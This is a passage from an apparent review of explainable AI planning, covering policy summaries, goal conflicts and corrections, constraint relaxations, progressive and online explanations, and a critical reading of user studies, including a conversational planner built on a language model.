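Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people would choose landmarks for a summary. They recruited 60 people and kept the 41 who correctly answered factual questions about the policy. Each participant chose four facts from a list of 13. Of the 164 choices, 125 (76%) were landmarks. Five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks, depending on the scenario, so between 38% and 46% of random choices would have been landmarks. The participants preferred landmarks, but none received a summary, so the study doesn't show what a reader would learn from one.

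By definition, landmarks exclude anything that happens in only some runs. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a charged battery, but the voltage sometimes drops too low on the way, so it has to visit a dock. The dock is not a landmark, so the summary would omit the only step likely to surprise the user and would just say "reach the storeroom, then get the parcel".

If little depends on chance, almost every step becomes a landmark. In such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the task's landmarks. Their method also needs a model of the environment, which many reinforcement learning agents don't have.

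### Predicting the next action

McCalmon and colleagues tested how well graphs help people predict an agent's actions. They used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley but can't accelerate enough to drive straight up, so it first has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The researchers showed people one of three frames from a run, along with a graph. Participants picked the node that matched the frame. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked which action the agent would take next.

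Besides CAPS, the study included Topin and Veloso's graphs and graphs by Zahavy and colleagues (2016), whose nodes had pictures but no text.

| Graph | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

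The paper's abstract gives more impressive figures, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but these cover only the 20 participants in each group who took the longest. The table has 163 responses from 120 recruited participants, so some people must have answered more than once. The significance tests overstate the evidence if they treat those answers as independent.

The 3% accuracy without a graph is far below the 33% expected from random guessing among the car's three actions. McCalmon and colleagues chose Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive, and people who relied on intuition were nearly always wrong. The CAPS graph therefore corrected a strong false expectation. It might help less in a task where the agent does what people expect.

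The CAPS graph was also the only one with descriptions in words. Participants could match "high up on the left slope" to a picture of the car, but had little chance of matching an unlabeled node to it. The results are good evidence that labels help, but weaker evidence for the way CAPS groups states. To test the grouping, researchers would have to put similar labels on all three graphs.

Neither this study nor Amir and Amir's compares graphs with clips. A clip shows what the agent actually did, but the viewer has to infer what it would do in other situations. If she sees the delivery robot stop for one person, she may assume that it would also stop for a trolley. A graph covers situations that no clip shows, but it could be wrong if it groups people and trolleys together but the robot treats them differently.

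Lage and colleagues (2019) tried to make examples easier to generalize from. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the method uses assumptions about how people reason to choose states and actions that should help them guess the rest of the policy. Sreedharan and colleagues object that the method requires the user to already know something about the task.

More recent work uses language models to do some of the generalizing. *From Actions to Words* (2025) converts recordings of an agent's behavior into structured text, from which a language model writes a summary of its goals and strategy. The paper's user study compares these summaries with clips from HIGHLIGHTS, the 2018 method that was still a standard baseline. A written summary can state a general rule, such as "the robot stops for anything that moves", which viewers would otherwise have to infer from several clips. But without the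 recordings, readers can't check whether the robot ever met anything moving other than a person.

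## Explaining which goals cannot be achieved together

A policy summary describes what an agent will do, but it is little help to a user who has asked for more than the agent can do and has to decide what to give up. Suppose the delivery robot has 30 minutes before the building closes. It needs 26 minutes to get the parcel on board, and delivering a letter upstairs adds 10 minutes to any route, so it has time for either errand but not both.

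*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes the goal in classical planning as a hard constraint that every plan must fully satisfy. A classical planner would find no plan for the two errands. Oversubscription planning allows the planner to leave some goals out. An engineer marks each goal as hard, meaning every plan must achieve it, or soft, meaning it is optional, and sets a limit on the plan's total cost. For the robot, both errands are soft goals and the limit is 30 minutes.

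Planners for such tasks usually give each soft goal a reward and search for the plan with the highest total. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) assume instead that users find it hard to say in advance what each goal is worth. The user looks at a plan, criticizes it and asks for another, and often wants to know why a plan doesn't achieve a particular goal.

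### What every alternative has in common

The planner could answer by finding one alternative plan that achieves the goal and comparing it with the original, as Krarup and colleagues do. Eifler and colleagues object that the two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question. For example, if the user asks why the robot isn't delivering the letter, the planner might return a plan in which the robot delivers the letter and then drives to the kitchen. The user would see that the robot now leaves the parcel behind and finishes in a different place, but only the first difference is unavoidable.

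In one method, the explanation is a property that all the alternative plans share, such as "Every plan that delivers the letter leaves the parcel behind." This is more abstract than a comparison of two plans because it includes no steps.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans that achieve the hard goals within the cost limit, and let $A$ and $B$ be sets of soft goals. The statement

$$\Pi \models \bigwedge_{g \in A} g \;\Rightarrow\; \neg \bigwedge_{g \in B} g$$

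means that every plan in $\Pi$ that achieves all of $A$ misses at least one goal in $B$. This is true exactly when no plan achieves all the goals in $A$ and $B$ together. The two sides are therefore interchangeable: if delivering the letter rules out the parcel, fetching the parcel rules out the letter.

Such statements depend on the situation as well as on logic. In one of the paper's examples, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages, but not all three. Delivering the first package therefore means giving up at least one of the others. With 16 units, this is no longer true, because $\Pi$ includes plans that deliver all three.

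### Properties of a plan

The goals so far are facts that should be true when the plan ends. A plan property is more general and can be any yes-or-no feature of a plan. Eifler and colleagues include properties that depend on which actions the plan uses, such as "the truck avoids this road" or "both packages travel in the same truck". To handle the road property, the program adds a marker to the planning model that switches on when the truck uses the road. Avoiding the road then becomes an ordinary soft goal that the marker is off at the end.

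Users may also care about order. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) gives the example of the order in which someone visits several people. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, express such properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. "Deliver the letter before fetching the parcel" could be written as

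$$\neg\,\text{parcel on board} \;\; \mathcal{U} \;\; \text{letter delivered}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The program translates the formula into a small automaton that follows the plan step by step, and the soft goal is for the automaton to finish in an accepting state. This formula is also true of a plan that delivers the letter and never fetches the parcel, so a user who wants both has to keep the parcel as a separate goal.

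In their delivery example, a user asks why package A doesn't arrive before package B. The answer is that delivering A first would require loading A more than once or having a truck use a road the user wants it to avoid.

Eifler and colleagues describe the properties as an abstraction level for explaining the plans. An engineer can adjust this level by choosing more or fewer properties, or broader or narrower ones, but they leave open how to choose. The choice matters because an explanation can include only the properties on the list. If the delivery robot's list contains only the parcel and the letter, no explanation can include recharging.

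### Conflicts and corrections

A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. For the delivery robot, {parcel, letter} is a conflict. If the robot could also switch on the lobby lights on its way out, {parcel, letter, lights} would be unsolvable too, but it would not be a conflict, because dropping the lights would still leave two goals that no plan can achieve together.

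A minimal correction set, or correction, is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicts to answer "why not?" and corrections to answer "how could I?"

Their example is a parent planning an afternoon with three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, so they conflict, while shopping fits with either. The only conflict is {cooking, match}, and there are two corrections, {cooking} and {match}. (The paper's text misprints the conflict as two sets with one goal each, which would mean that the parent could neither cook nor go to the match.)

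Suppose the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1:

| Correction | Goals that remain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop cooking | match, shopping | 4 |
| Drop the match | cooking, shopping | 3 |

The best choice is the match and shopping. More generally, when a plan's value is the sum of the values of the goals it achieves, the best plan drops the least valuable correction. The planner can list the corrections without being given the values, so the parent can decide what matters after seeing the options.

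With more than one conflict, each correction has to include at least one goal from every conflict. Otherwise some conflict would remain intact, and the remaining goals would still be unsolvable. The corrections are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts:

$$\text{corrections} = \text{HIT}(\text{conflicts})$$

The logic-based method of model reconciliation uses the same idea to find short explanations, but searches for the smallest hitting set. For goal conflicts, a "minimal" correction is one that contains no unnecessary goal, so one minimal correction can be larger than another. In one of Eifler and colleagues' benchmark tasks, a rover can take an image, a soil sample and a rock sample, but the image conflicts with each sample separately. One correction drops the image, and the other drops both samples.

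This example also shows how easily people can misread a conflict. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021), three users asked whether satisfying one property in a conflict excluded just one of the others or all of them. The paper answers that it excludes all of them because conflicts are minimal, but minimality implies the opposite. If {image, soil, rock} were a single conflict, the rover could take the image and either sample, giving up only the other. The image rules out both samples only because it forms a separate conflict with each. An interface should show whether users would lose one of the other properties or all of them.

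### Answering a question about one plan

Most conflicts are irrelevant to any particular question. Let $P$ be the goals that the current plan achieves and $Q$ the goals the user is asking about. Fouilhé and colleagues take every conflict that contains only goals from $P$ and $Q$, remove the goals in $Q$ and keep the smallest sets that remain:

$$\min\nolimits_{\subseteq} \{\, C \setminus Q \;:\; C \text{ is a conflict and } C \subseteq P \cup Q \,\}$$

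Suppose the parent's plan includes the match and shopping, and she asks why it leaves out cooking. The program takes the conflict {cooking, match} and removes cooking from it, which leaves the match. It can then answer, "Because you would have to miss the match."

Two special cases need a different answer. If the formula produces no sets, she can add the goal without giving anything up. The planner only has to achieve the goals she has insisted on, so it may leave out others it could also have achieved. If the formula produces the empty set, no plan can achieve the goals she asked about, whatever other goals she drops.

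### Too many conflicts

To find all the conflicts, a program can start with the full set of soft goals and use a planner to check whether any plan achieves them all. If not, it removes each goal in turn and tests the smaller sets in the same way. An unsolvable set is a conflict if removing any single goal makes it solvable. The program can also start with no goals and add them one at a time. Eifler and colleagues found that either search may need exponentially many planner calls. With 19 goals, there are 524,288 sets.

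Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues avoid the repeated planning. One of their algorithms searches through the reachable states once, records which sets of goals it has achieved, and then works out the conflicts from the largest sets. On 1,517 benchmark tasks with a tight cost limit, it finished 1,189, compared with 1,026 for the best earlier method. Temporal properties were harder. In one package-delivery problem, their other new algorithm solved five instances with two such properties, but none with six or more.

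Better algorithms can't reduce the number of conflicts. The main task in the 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues, planning a family's afternoon with 19 goals, had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. In the worst case, the family would have time for any nine of the goals but never ten, and each of the 92,378 possible sets of ten would be a conflict.

In that worst case, a person would say "you have time for nine". Eifler and colleagues noticed the same thing in a task from the card game Freecell with four suits. Every set of three suits was a conflict, and they suggest that "it is only possible to finish two card suits" would be a better explanation than the list. They left finding such summaries automatically to future work. Gripper, in which a robot carries interchangeable balls from one room to another, was the benchmark with the most conflicts on average. With a tight cost limit, its tasks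 averaged 784 conflicts and one had 3,060. A user would have to work out from that list that it doesn't matter which balls the robot leaves behind.

For less regular tasks, there may be no such shortcut. If each of the 224 conflicts in the family task contained three goals, an average goal would be part of about 35 of them. The parent who asks why she can't take grandma shopping could then get dozens of correct answers. Restricting the answers to the current plan helps, but several may remain. She needs to see only the ones she might act on, and those depend on her preferences, which the program doesn't know. Fouilhé and colleagues have a language model select and summarize the conflicts in conversation.

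### Do conflicts help people find better plans?

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes an early tool for this kind of planning and a small preliminary study. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger online study with three tasks: a family afternoon, a package-delivery problem and a Mars rover mission. Participants chose which properties the plan had to satisfy, received a plan, and could then change their choice. Each property was worth a fixed number of points, but neither the planner nor the explanation program used these points. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that depended on the value of their best plan.

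For each task, the researchers collected 50 runs from people who could ask why a plan lacked a property or why no plan existed, and 50 from people who could not. Both groups could request as many plans as they had time for, so they could find conflicts between properties by trial and error. To make this harder, the researchers included few conflicts between only two properties.

Participants with explanations had better plans on average throughout all three tasks. The table gives the p-values for this difference, which are low when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large:

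| Task | Properties | Conflicts | After 9 min | After 18 min | After 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Package delivery | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the delivery task, both groups made similar progress at first, but the group without explanations slowed down earlier. In the rover task, that group eventually caught up. The researchers attribute this partly to the task's complexity, because people who had used the tool before did better than newcomers. Among experienced users, the advantage of explanations was larger but still not significant.

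How the researchers selected participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question, which removed a quarter of the first-time users. These people may have been less motivated or more confused than the rest, and the other group had no equivalent filter. Many participants returned for later tasks in the same group, so the imbalance could have carried over from the first task, the delivery, to the family afternoon.

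Better plans also don't necessarily mean better understanding, although the paper treats them as a sign of it. The answer to a "why not?" question names the conflicting properties, so a participant could improve her plan by dropping the one worth the fewest points, without knowing anything about fuel or opening times. Such answers are still useful for choosing a plan, and participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness.

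Participants who received no explanations also described the explanations they would have liked. Sixteen percent of the answers mentioned conflicts between properties, which supports the approach. Another 14% were questions about the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came. Correcting the user's model of the task would answer these questions, but a list of conflicts doesn't.

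### What would have to change

In the 2021 version of the study, one participant wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. A conflict can't explain this because it shows that some goals can't be achieved together, but not what prevents it.

*Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, 2022) describes how to find the smallest change to a time limit or resource that would remove a conflict between goals. In its example, a rover can upload data to a satellite only between times 4 and 6, which isn't long enough for two particular samples. The program considers 25 versions of this window, with opening times from 0 to 4 and closing times from 6 to 10. It finds that the rover could upload both samples if the window opened three units earlier or closed one unit later.

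A window from 3 to 7 would also work, but the program leaves it out because a window from 4 to 7 is enough. The explanation consists of every version in which the conflict disappears but would return if the window were any narrower. The program treats a resource the same way, raising the starting amount one unit at a time.

Like the abstractions of Krarup and colleagues, these relaxations keep every existing plan valid. An abstraction often removes a limit altogether, while a relaxation shows how far the limit would have to move. Goals that are achievable in one version are also achievable in every looser one. The researchers' two algorithms reuse such results across versions. In their experiments, both were significantly faster than a program that analyzed every version separately.

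Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, make a related argument about systems in which users enter requirements that may contradict each other. Such systems commonly tell users to drop some requirements, which is less informative than showing how to relax them.

Removing a conflict may not let the user achieve all her goals. If the satellite window closes one unit later, the rover can upload the two samples, but it may not have time for a third. The three samples would then form a new conflict, which the old one had hidden. Users also can't change every limit. A mission planner may be able to book a longer satellite window, but a parent can't change when a match starts.

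### Why the goals conflict

For the delivery robot, the relaxation would be six more minutes, since the two errands take 36 minutes and the robot has only 30. If an engineer also lets the program vary the battery's starting voltage, a second relaxation is to start the battery 0.9 volts higher. The robot could then skip the dock and do both errands in 14 minutes. This second answer comes closer to a reason, but the user still has to work out how 0.9 volts could save 22 minutes.

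Eifler and colleagues suggest another way to explain a conflict, which is to add plan properties that fill in the steps between the two goals. The engineer could add "the robot recharges" and "the robot doesn't recharge" to the list. The program would then find three conflicts that matter here:

| Conflict | What it means |
|---|---|
| Parcel, letter | Every plan that fetches the parcel leaves the letter undelivered. |
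| Parcel, no recharging | Every plan that fetches the parcel includes recharging. |
| Letter, recharging | Every plan that includes recharging leaves the letter undelivered. |

The last conflict holds because driving to the dock, recharging and delivering the letter would take 32 minutes. The second and third conflicts together explain the first, because the robot can't fetch the parcel without recharging, and recharging leaves too little time for the letter. To get this explanation, however, the engineer had to suspect before the program ran that recharging mattered. Removing details from the planning model could identify the battery without that hint, because the battery is already in the model.

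## Letting the user ask for more detail

A user who hears that the delivery robot can't both fetch the parcel and deliver the letter may just choose one. She may also want to know how long each errand takes, why the robot has to recharge, or how low its battery is. The robot can't tell from her first question how much detail she wants, but it can start with a short answer and let her ask for more.

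### The argument for follow-up questions

A robot can estimate the right level of detail from a user's foil, the terms she knows or data about earlier users, but the estimate can be wrong. Her follow-up questions are more direct evidence. If the robot says it is getting ready and she asks what that involves, she evidently needs the individual steps. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, add that the right level changes during an explanation because people's understanding develops. They cite research in which people preferred simple explanations but sometimes asked for more detailed ones.

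A dialogue can also work without assuming that the robot knows the user's model. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, by Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), the user begins by asking about a decision. The robot supports the decision with an argument, and either side can then give a counterargument. The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or objections and says that she understands, even if she doesn't agree. What she says could also improve the robot's estimate of her model, and *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) emphasizes the need for methods that infer and update such a model.

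The main objection is that a user may not know what to ask. Suppose the robot says only that it is getting ready, and she assumes it is waiting for the storeroom to open. The answer makes sense to her, so she has no reason to ask about the battery, and she might tell a dialogue system that she understands. Participants in the search-and-rescue study of model reconciliation also often failed to ask when the theory predicted they would. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to formulate questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended.

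The machine can take some of the initiative instead. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to ask the questions when the person who knows the task better has no interest in correcting it. The machine can also suggest questions for the user to choose from, or decide when to tell her each fact.

### Putting the facts in a helpful order

In progressive explanation, the robot decides what to tell the user but gives her one fact at a time. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, proposed limiting the mental effort each step requires. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, give an example of a bad order, in which the early facts encourage a plan that the last one rules out. Amy suggests going to an outlet store. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally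 that the shops are closed for a holiday.

If $M_0$ is the user's original model and $M_i$ is her model after the $i$-th fact, the robot looks for the order that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(M_{i-1}, M_i)$$

where $\rho$ is the effort of understanding one change. The researchers estimate this effort partly from how much each fact changes the plan she expects.

The Fetch robot that has to carry a block shows how this works. Its user has three things to learn: moving requires a tucked arm (A), moving requires a lowered torso (B), and tucking the arm also lowers the torso (C). The table shows what she expects the robot to do before it moves:

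| Order | After the first fact | After the second | After the third | Steps added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | tuck | tuck | tuck | 1 |
| A, B, C | tuck | tuck and crouch | tuck | 3 |
| B, A, C | crouch | tuck and crouch | tuck | 3 |

She ends up with the same knowledge each time, but only in the first order does she never have to take back a step.

Zakershahrak and colleagues learned the effort measure from people's own explanations using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behavior what someone is trying to maximize. Their equations are inconsistent, because the definition minimizes $\rho$ while the learning method treats it as a reward and maximizes it. The published weights for plan changes are positive, so the program would favor orders that change the plan more. The researchers may have reversed the sign somewhere without saying so.

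In their first experiment, participants explained to a trapped person how an earthquake had changed an office building. The program learned from 66 explanations and matched 23 of 27 explanations of new scenarios. This suggests people's preferences about order are fairly predictable, but the researchers don't report how often a simpler rule would have matched.

In the second experiment, new participants had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant. They learned about the dangerous locations in the program's order, in a random order, or in order of distance from the start. With the program's order, 26 of 27 found the right route, compared with 41 of 48 with the random order and 8 of 12 with the distance order. The group given the program's order also reported the lowest workload.

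The difference in accuracy between the program's order and the random one could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, excluding people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slowed people down, the time limit would have excluded some of the people the order affected most.

### Explaining a step when it comes up

A robot can also give an explanation in parts as it works. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice assistant that helps a man get ready for work on an unusual day. When he is about to make coffee, the assistant tells him that the beans have run out, and when he needs to call a taxi, it tells him that his car is broken.

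To time an explanation, the robot compares its plan with the one the user expects and finds the first action where they differ. It gives her the relevant facts just before that action. The delivery robot could mention its battery as it turns towards the dock, and wait until it leaves the dock to mention that a corridor is blocked.

The researchers developed three versions, which differ in how much of the plan has to make sense to her:

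- **The plan so far:** Her expected plan must match the robot's plan up to the current point, and later facts must not make her doubt earlier steps.
- **The next action:** Only the next action has to match. This assumes that she is too busy to reconsider what the robot has already done.
- **Any matching plan:** If several plans look equally good to her, only one of them has to begin the way the robot's does.

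On ten benchmark problems, each part of an online explanation averaged 1 to 1.7 changes to the user's model, while a minimally complete explanation delivered all at once contained three to six. But the smaller parts can add up to a longer explanation. In the rover problems, the next-action version required seven or eight changes in total.

In the user study, 150 people supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The researchers had left some facts out of the instructions, such as the rover's limited storage. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable, including two random actions that the researchers had inserted. Some participants received the whole explanation at the start, while others received it in randomly chosen parts, evenly spaced through the plan.

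| Explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| All at once | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Online: plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Online: next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Online: any matching plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

An explanation split into random parts did worse than an undivided one, so splitting alone doesn't account for the benefit of online explanation. A fact seems to help when the user hears it just before the action it explains.

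The results provide less evidence about whether explanations help people catch errors. The researchers discarded the responses of people who failed to identify the two inserted actions, so the table mainly shows how often the rest questioned normal behavior. This excluded 10 to 12 of the 30 people in each group. Online explanations therefore reduced false alarms but apparently had little effect on how many supervisors missed a real fault.

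### Learning how much detail to give

These methods control the order and timing of an explanation but not its level of abstraction. *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) adds a choice between two levels. In its example, set in another damaged building, the robot can say that the power is out, or that a keypad has locked a door and the elevator has stopped working. The robot starts with the general statement and adds detail until the person can understand why its action differs from what they expected.

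The designer supplies the general statements and groups the detailed changes under five headings. The robot uses reinforcement learning to decide which heading to explain next, and a planner handles the details under that heading.

The researchers recruited 68 people and used 54 responses. They compared the new method with their two earlier ones in a task where 3 of 36 actions were wrong:

| Method | Explanations per scenario | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
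|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 4.3 | 94.4% | 3.2 |
| Online | 9.3 | 86.6% | 4.7 |
| Progressive | 9.0 | 77.5% | 7.2 |

The two-level method did best, but it gave fewer than half as many explanations, so its advantage could come from abstraction, brevity or both.

The paper's text describes the 94.4% as the share of human responses that the program matched (51 of 54), and the researchers treat this as proof that it learned people's preferences about detail. The results table instead presents the figure as a measure of accuracy on the plan. Participants had to work out the robot's next action and intention, and the described procedure didn't let them choose between a general and a detailed explanation. The result therefore suggests that they could follow what the robot was doing, but it is weak evidence that the program learned how much detail they wanted.

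### Drilling down through an explanation

In a drill-down explanation, the user chooses how much detail to see. Finzel and colleagues built a system that explains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. The classifier learned when one organism would track down another in a small world of animals and plants, where carnivores track down herbivores and herbivores track down plants.

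The user can ask for three levels of explanation:

1. **Global:** What does "tracks down" mean? The system gives the general rules.
2. **Local:** Why does Bobby track down the dandelion? Because Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant.
3. **Drill-down:** Why is Bobby a herbivore? Because he is a rabbit, and rabbits are herbivores.

The answers come from an explanatory tree, which the program builds while proving that an example fits the rules. Each statement in the tree has its reasons directly below it. The user can keep asking for reasons until she reaches a basic fact, where she can ask for a picture. She can also go back up the tree and try another branch.

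The same approach might help with the proofs that Seegebarth and colleagues generate from task hierarchies, because a single step can have hundreds of them. With drill-down, the delivery robot could say it is driving to the dock to get ready. The user could then ask what getting ready involves or what it is for, and would see only the reasons she asked about.

The tree still limits what the user can learn. It stops at "the battery is not charged" if the planning model contains no reason for that, even though she may want to know who forgot to dock the robot. The system also has no tree for a false statement, because a proof explains why something is true. It can explain why Bobby tracks down the dandelion but not why the dandelion doesn't track down Bobby, and people often ask this second kind of question about plans. Finzel and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept and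 had not yet tested with users whether asking for more detail improves understanding.

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) describes a similar process for plans. The planner presents arguments for its plan and explains them in more detail when the user objects. The dialogue can also end with the conclusion that the plan is invalid. But both sides have to follow formal rules about what they can say next, which makes the dialogue less natural than ordinary conversation.

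### A language model between the user and the planner

A language model can let people phrase their questions however they like. Fouilhé and colleagues built a conversational system for users who have more goals than they can achieve. Language models handle the wording, while a separate program calculates which goals conflict and which ones the user could drop. The system works in four steps:

1. **Suggest questions.** A language model offers one to three questions that fit the current plan. The researchers added this step because of the difficulties in their pilot study.
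2. **Translate the question.** Another language model matches the user's words to one of six question types and a list of goals. "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a question about whether shopping is possible.
3. **Calculate the answer.** The explanation program finds the relevant conflicts or corrections.
4. **Put the answer into words.** If the user asks how she can find time to cook dinner and the program returns the children's match, a third language model tells her that she would have to cancel the match.

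The question types came from an interview with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. The user can ask why a goal is missing, whether it is possible, how to achieve it and what would happen if she insisted on it. She can also ask why a set of goals is impossible and how to fix it. Before answering a question that needs a calculation, the system shows her how it interpreted her words, so she can notice a mistake.

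The user can then ask for more or less detail. The researchers' instructions to the language model include an example in which a family's goals have five conflicts. The model lists them and suggests dropping the plan to cook lunch. When the user asks which conflicts would remain, the model answers that dropping lunch resolves three and that stopping Alice from hanging out with friends would resolve the other two. It can answer without a new calculation because it has already received all the conflicts and corrections.

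### Comparing conversation with templates

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 people recruited online, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. Each of the 19 goals was worth points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £5 depending on their best plan. Sixty-six people used the conversational system. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from simple templates.

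| | Templates | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of best plan (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 min | 13.9 min |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in plan value was not statistically significant. People in the conversation group asked half as many questions, but they didn't necessarily need less information, because one question could trigger several calculations. Their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 calculations on average. For example, the system often suggested asking whether any other goals could be added to the plan, which required a separate calculation for each remaining goal. With templates, participants had to ask about each goal individually.

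The conversation group gave higher average ratings on every item in the final questionnaire. The difference was significant only for the items asking whether the explanations helped them improve their plans and whether the explanations made the task easier. Since the plans were about equally good, conversation seems to have made the task more comfortable without making people noticeably better at it.

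Users don't always prefer explanations from language models. Love and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which people found such explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones. Fouilhé and colleagues compared two whole interfaces, so the higher ratings could be due to the suggested questions, the combined answers or the chat format.

Participants picked 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions, so the suggestions were popular. But nobody used the conversational system without them, so it is unclear whether they helped people find questions they would otherwise have missed. Suggestions can also narrow what people ask. People in the conversation group asked whether a goal was possible much more often than any other type of question. The researchers think this may be because the system often suggested such a question.

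(The 61.7% refers to 1,679 questions, more than twice as many as 66 people would ask at 11.4 each. The larger number may include a practice task, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The median conversation had two turns, one question and one answer. The researchers infer that in the other half of cases, users decided a single explanation was not enough. But a user may also continue because the first answer was unclear, or stop because she has given up. The language models were also instructed to try to engage the user in conversation and allowed to suggest follow-up questions, so some of the longer conversations may be due more to these instructions than to the users' needs.

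### Does asking more questions help?

In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to have better plans. The correlation was 0.33, so the number of questions accounts for about 11% of the variation in plan value. The template group showed no significant correlation. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversational explanations build on each other and template ones don't.

The correlation doesn't show that asking questions improved the plans. Participants decided how many questions to ask, so more motivated people may have asked more and worked harder on their plans. Someone who understood the task well could think of more useful questions and would probably have scored well without asking them. Success could also have led to more questions, if people who were making progress kept exploring while others lost interest.

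The researchers also divided the number of questions by the number of plans each person tried. The correlation fell to 0.25 but remained significant, so it isn't only a result of some people trying more plans. Differences in motivation or ability could still explain it. To test whether asking helps, researchers could randomly limit some participants to a few questions and let others ask as many as they liked.

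The comparison between the two groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. It doesn't show that conversation clearly improved the plans. Both groups received explanations, so the study can't show how much either kind helped compared with no explanations. For that comparison, the researchers rely on the 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues.

The task also left out much of what a conversational planner is supposed to do. Participants saw which goals a plan achieved but not its steps, so they couldn't ask why one action came before another. To give everyone the same task, the researchers disabled the part that converts new wishes, such as "never bring kids shopping", into formal goals. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer models might do better at interpreting questions and wording answers.

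### Unchecked summaries

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system translated 91 correctly. In most of the other cases, it either asked for an unnecessary clarification or treated a question that needed a new calculation as a follow-up. The second error is more worrying because the language model then has to answer without the relevant result. They report that these errors usually led the user to ask for an additional clarification.

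The paper did not measure whether the language model's summaries of the formal explanations were correct, treating this as out of scope. A summary could easily go wrong. In the example with five conflicts, one is that the family can fit in any two of Alice's basketball training, her time with friends and her parent's laundry, but not all three. If the model shortened this to "basketball conflicts with the laundry", the user might give up one of them unnecessarily. The calculation would still be correct, but the user couldn't see the mistake because the system doesn't show the original list of conflicts.

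*TRACE-CS* (2024) describes a course-scheduling system that divides the work in a similar way. Each formal constraint has a short label in plain English, and the language model combines these labels into an answer, for example by grouping several prerequisite problems. An interface could show the labels beneath the answer so that a student could compare the two.

Keeping the original explanation would also help users who ask for a shorter version and later want the details. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a robot that compares two plans using an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate. A language model rewords the comparison, and the user can ask for a shorter version. In the paper's example, one plan has a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 3, and a shortened answer might say only that the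 first has the lower cost. If the user then asks for the costs, the robot can take both numbers from the original comparison, so the language model doesn't have to reconstruct them.

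## What user studies show about detail, prediction and correction

People who planned a family's day by talking with a language model rated its explanations higher than people who used templates rated theirs, but the two groups' plans were about equally good. A study can easily find higher ratings without better plans, because people can like an explanation without understanding the machine any better.

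### Six measures

Most user studies of explained plans and robot behavior use one or more of six measures. The table applies each one to the delivery robot and gives a reason a good score on it might be misleading.

| Measure | What a participant would do | Why a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say where the robot will go next | With few options, guesses are often right. |
| Spotting a fault | Reject a plan that skips the dock when the battery is low | Someone who rejects every plan catches every fault. |
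| Repair | Decide what to do when the robot gets stuck | The explanation may give the answer away. |
| Own performance | Steer the robot to the parcel herself | She may do well without knowing how the planner chooses. |
| Workload | Rate how demanding the task was | An explanation with little content is also easy to read. |
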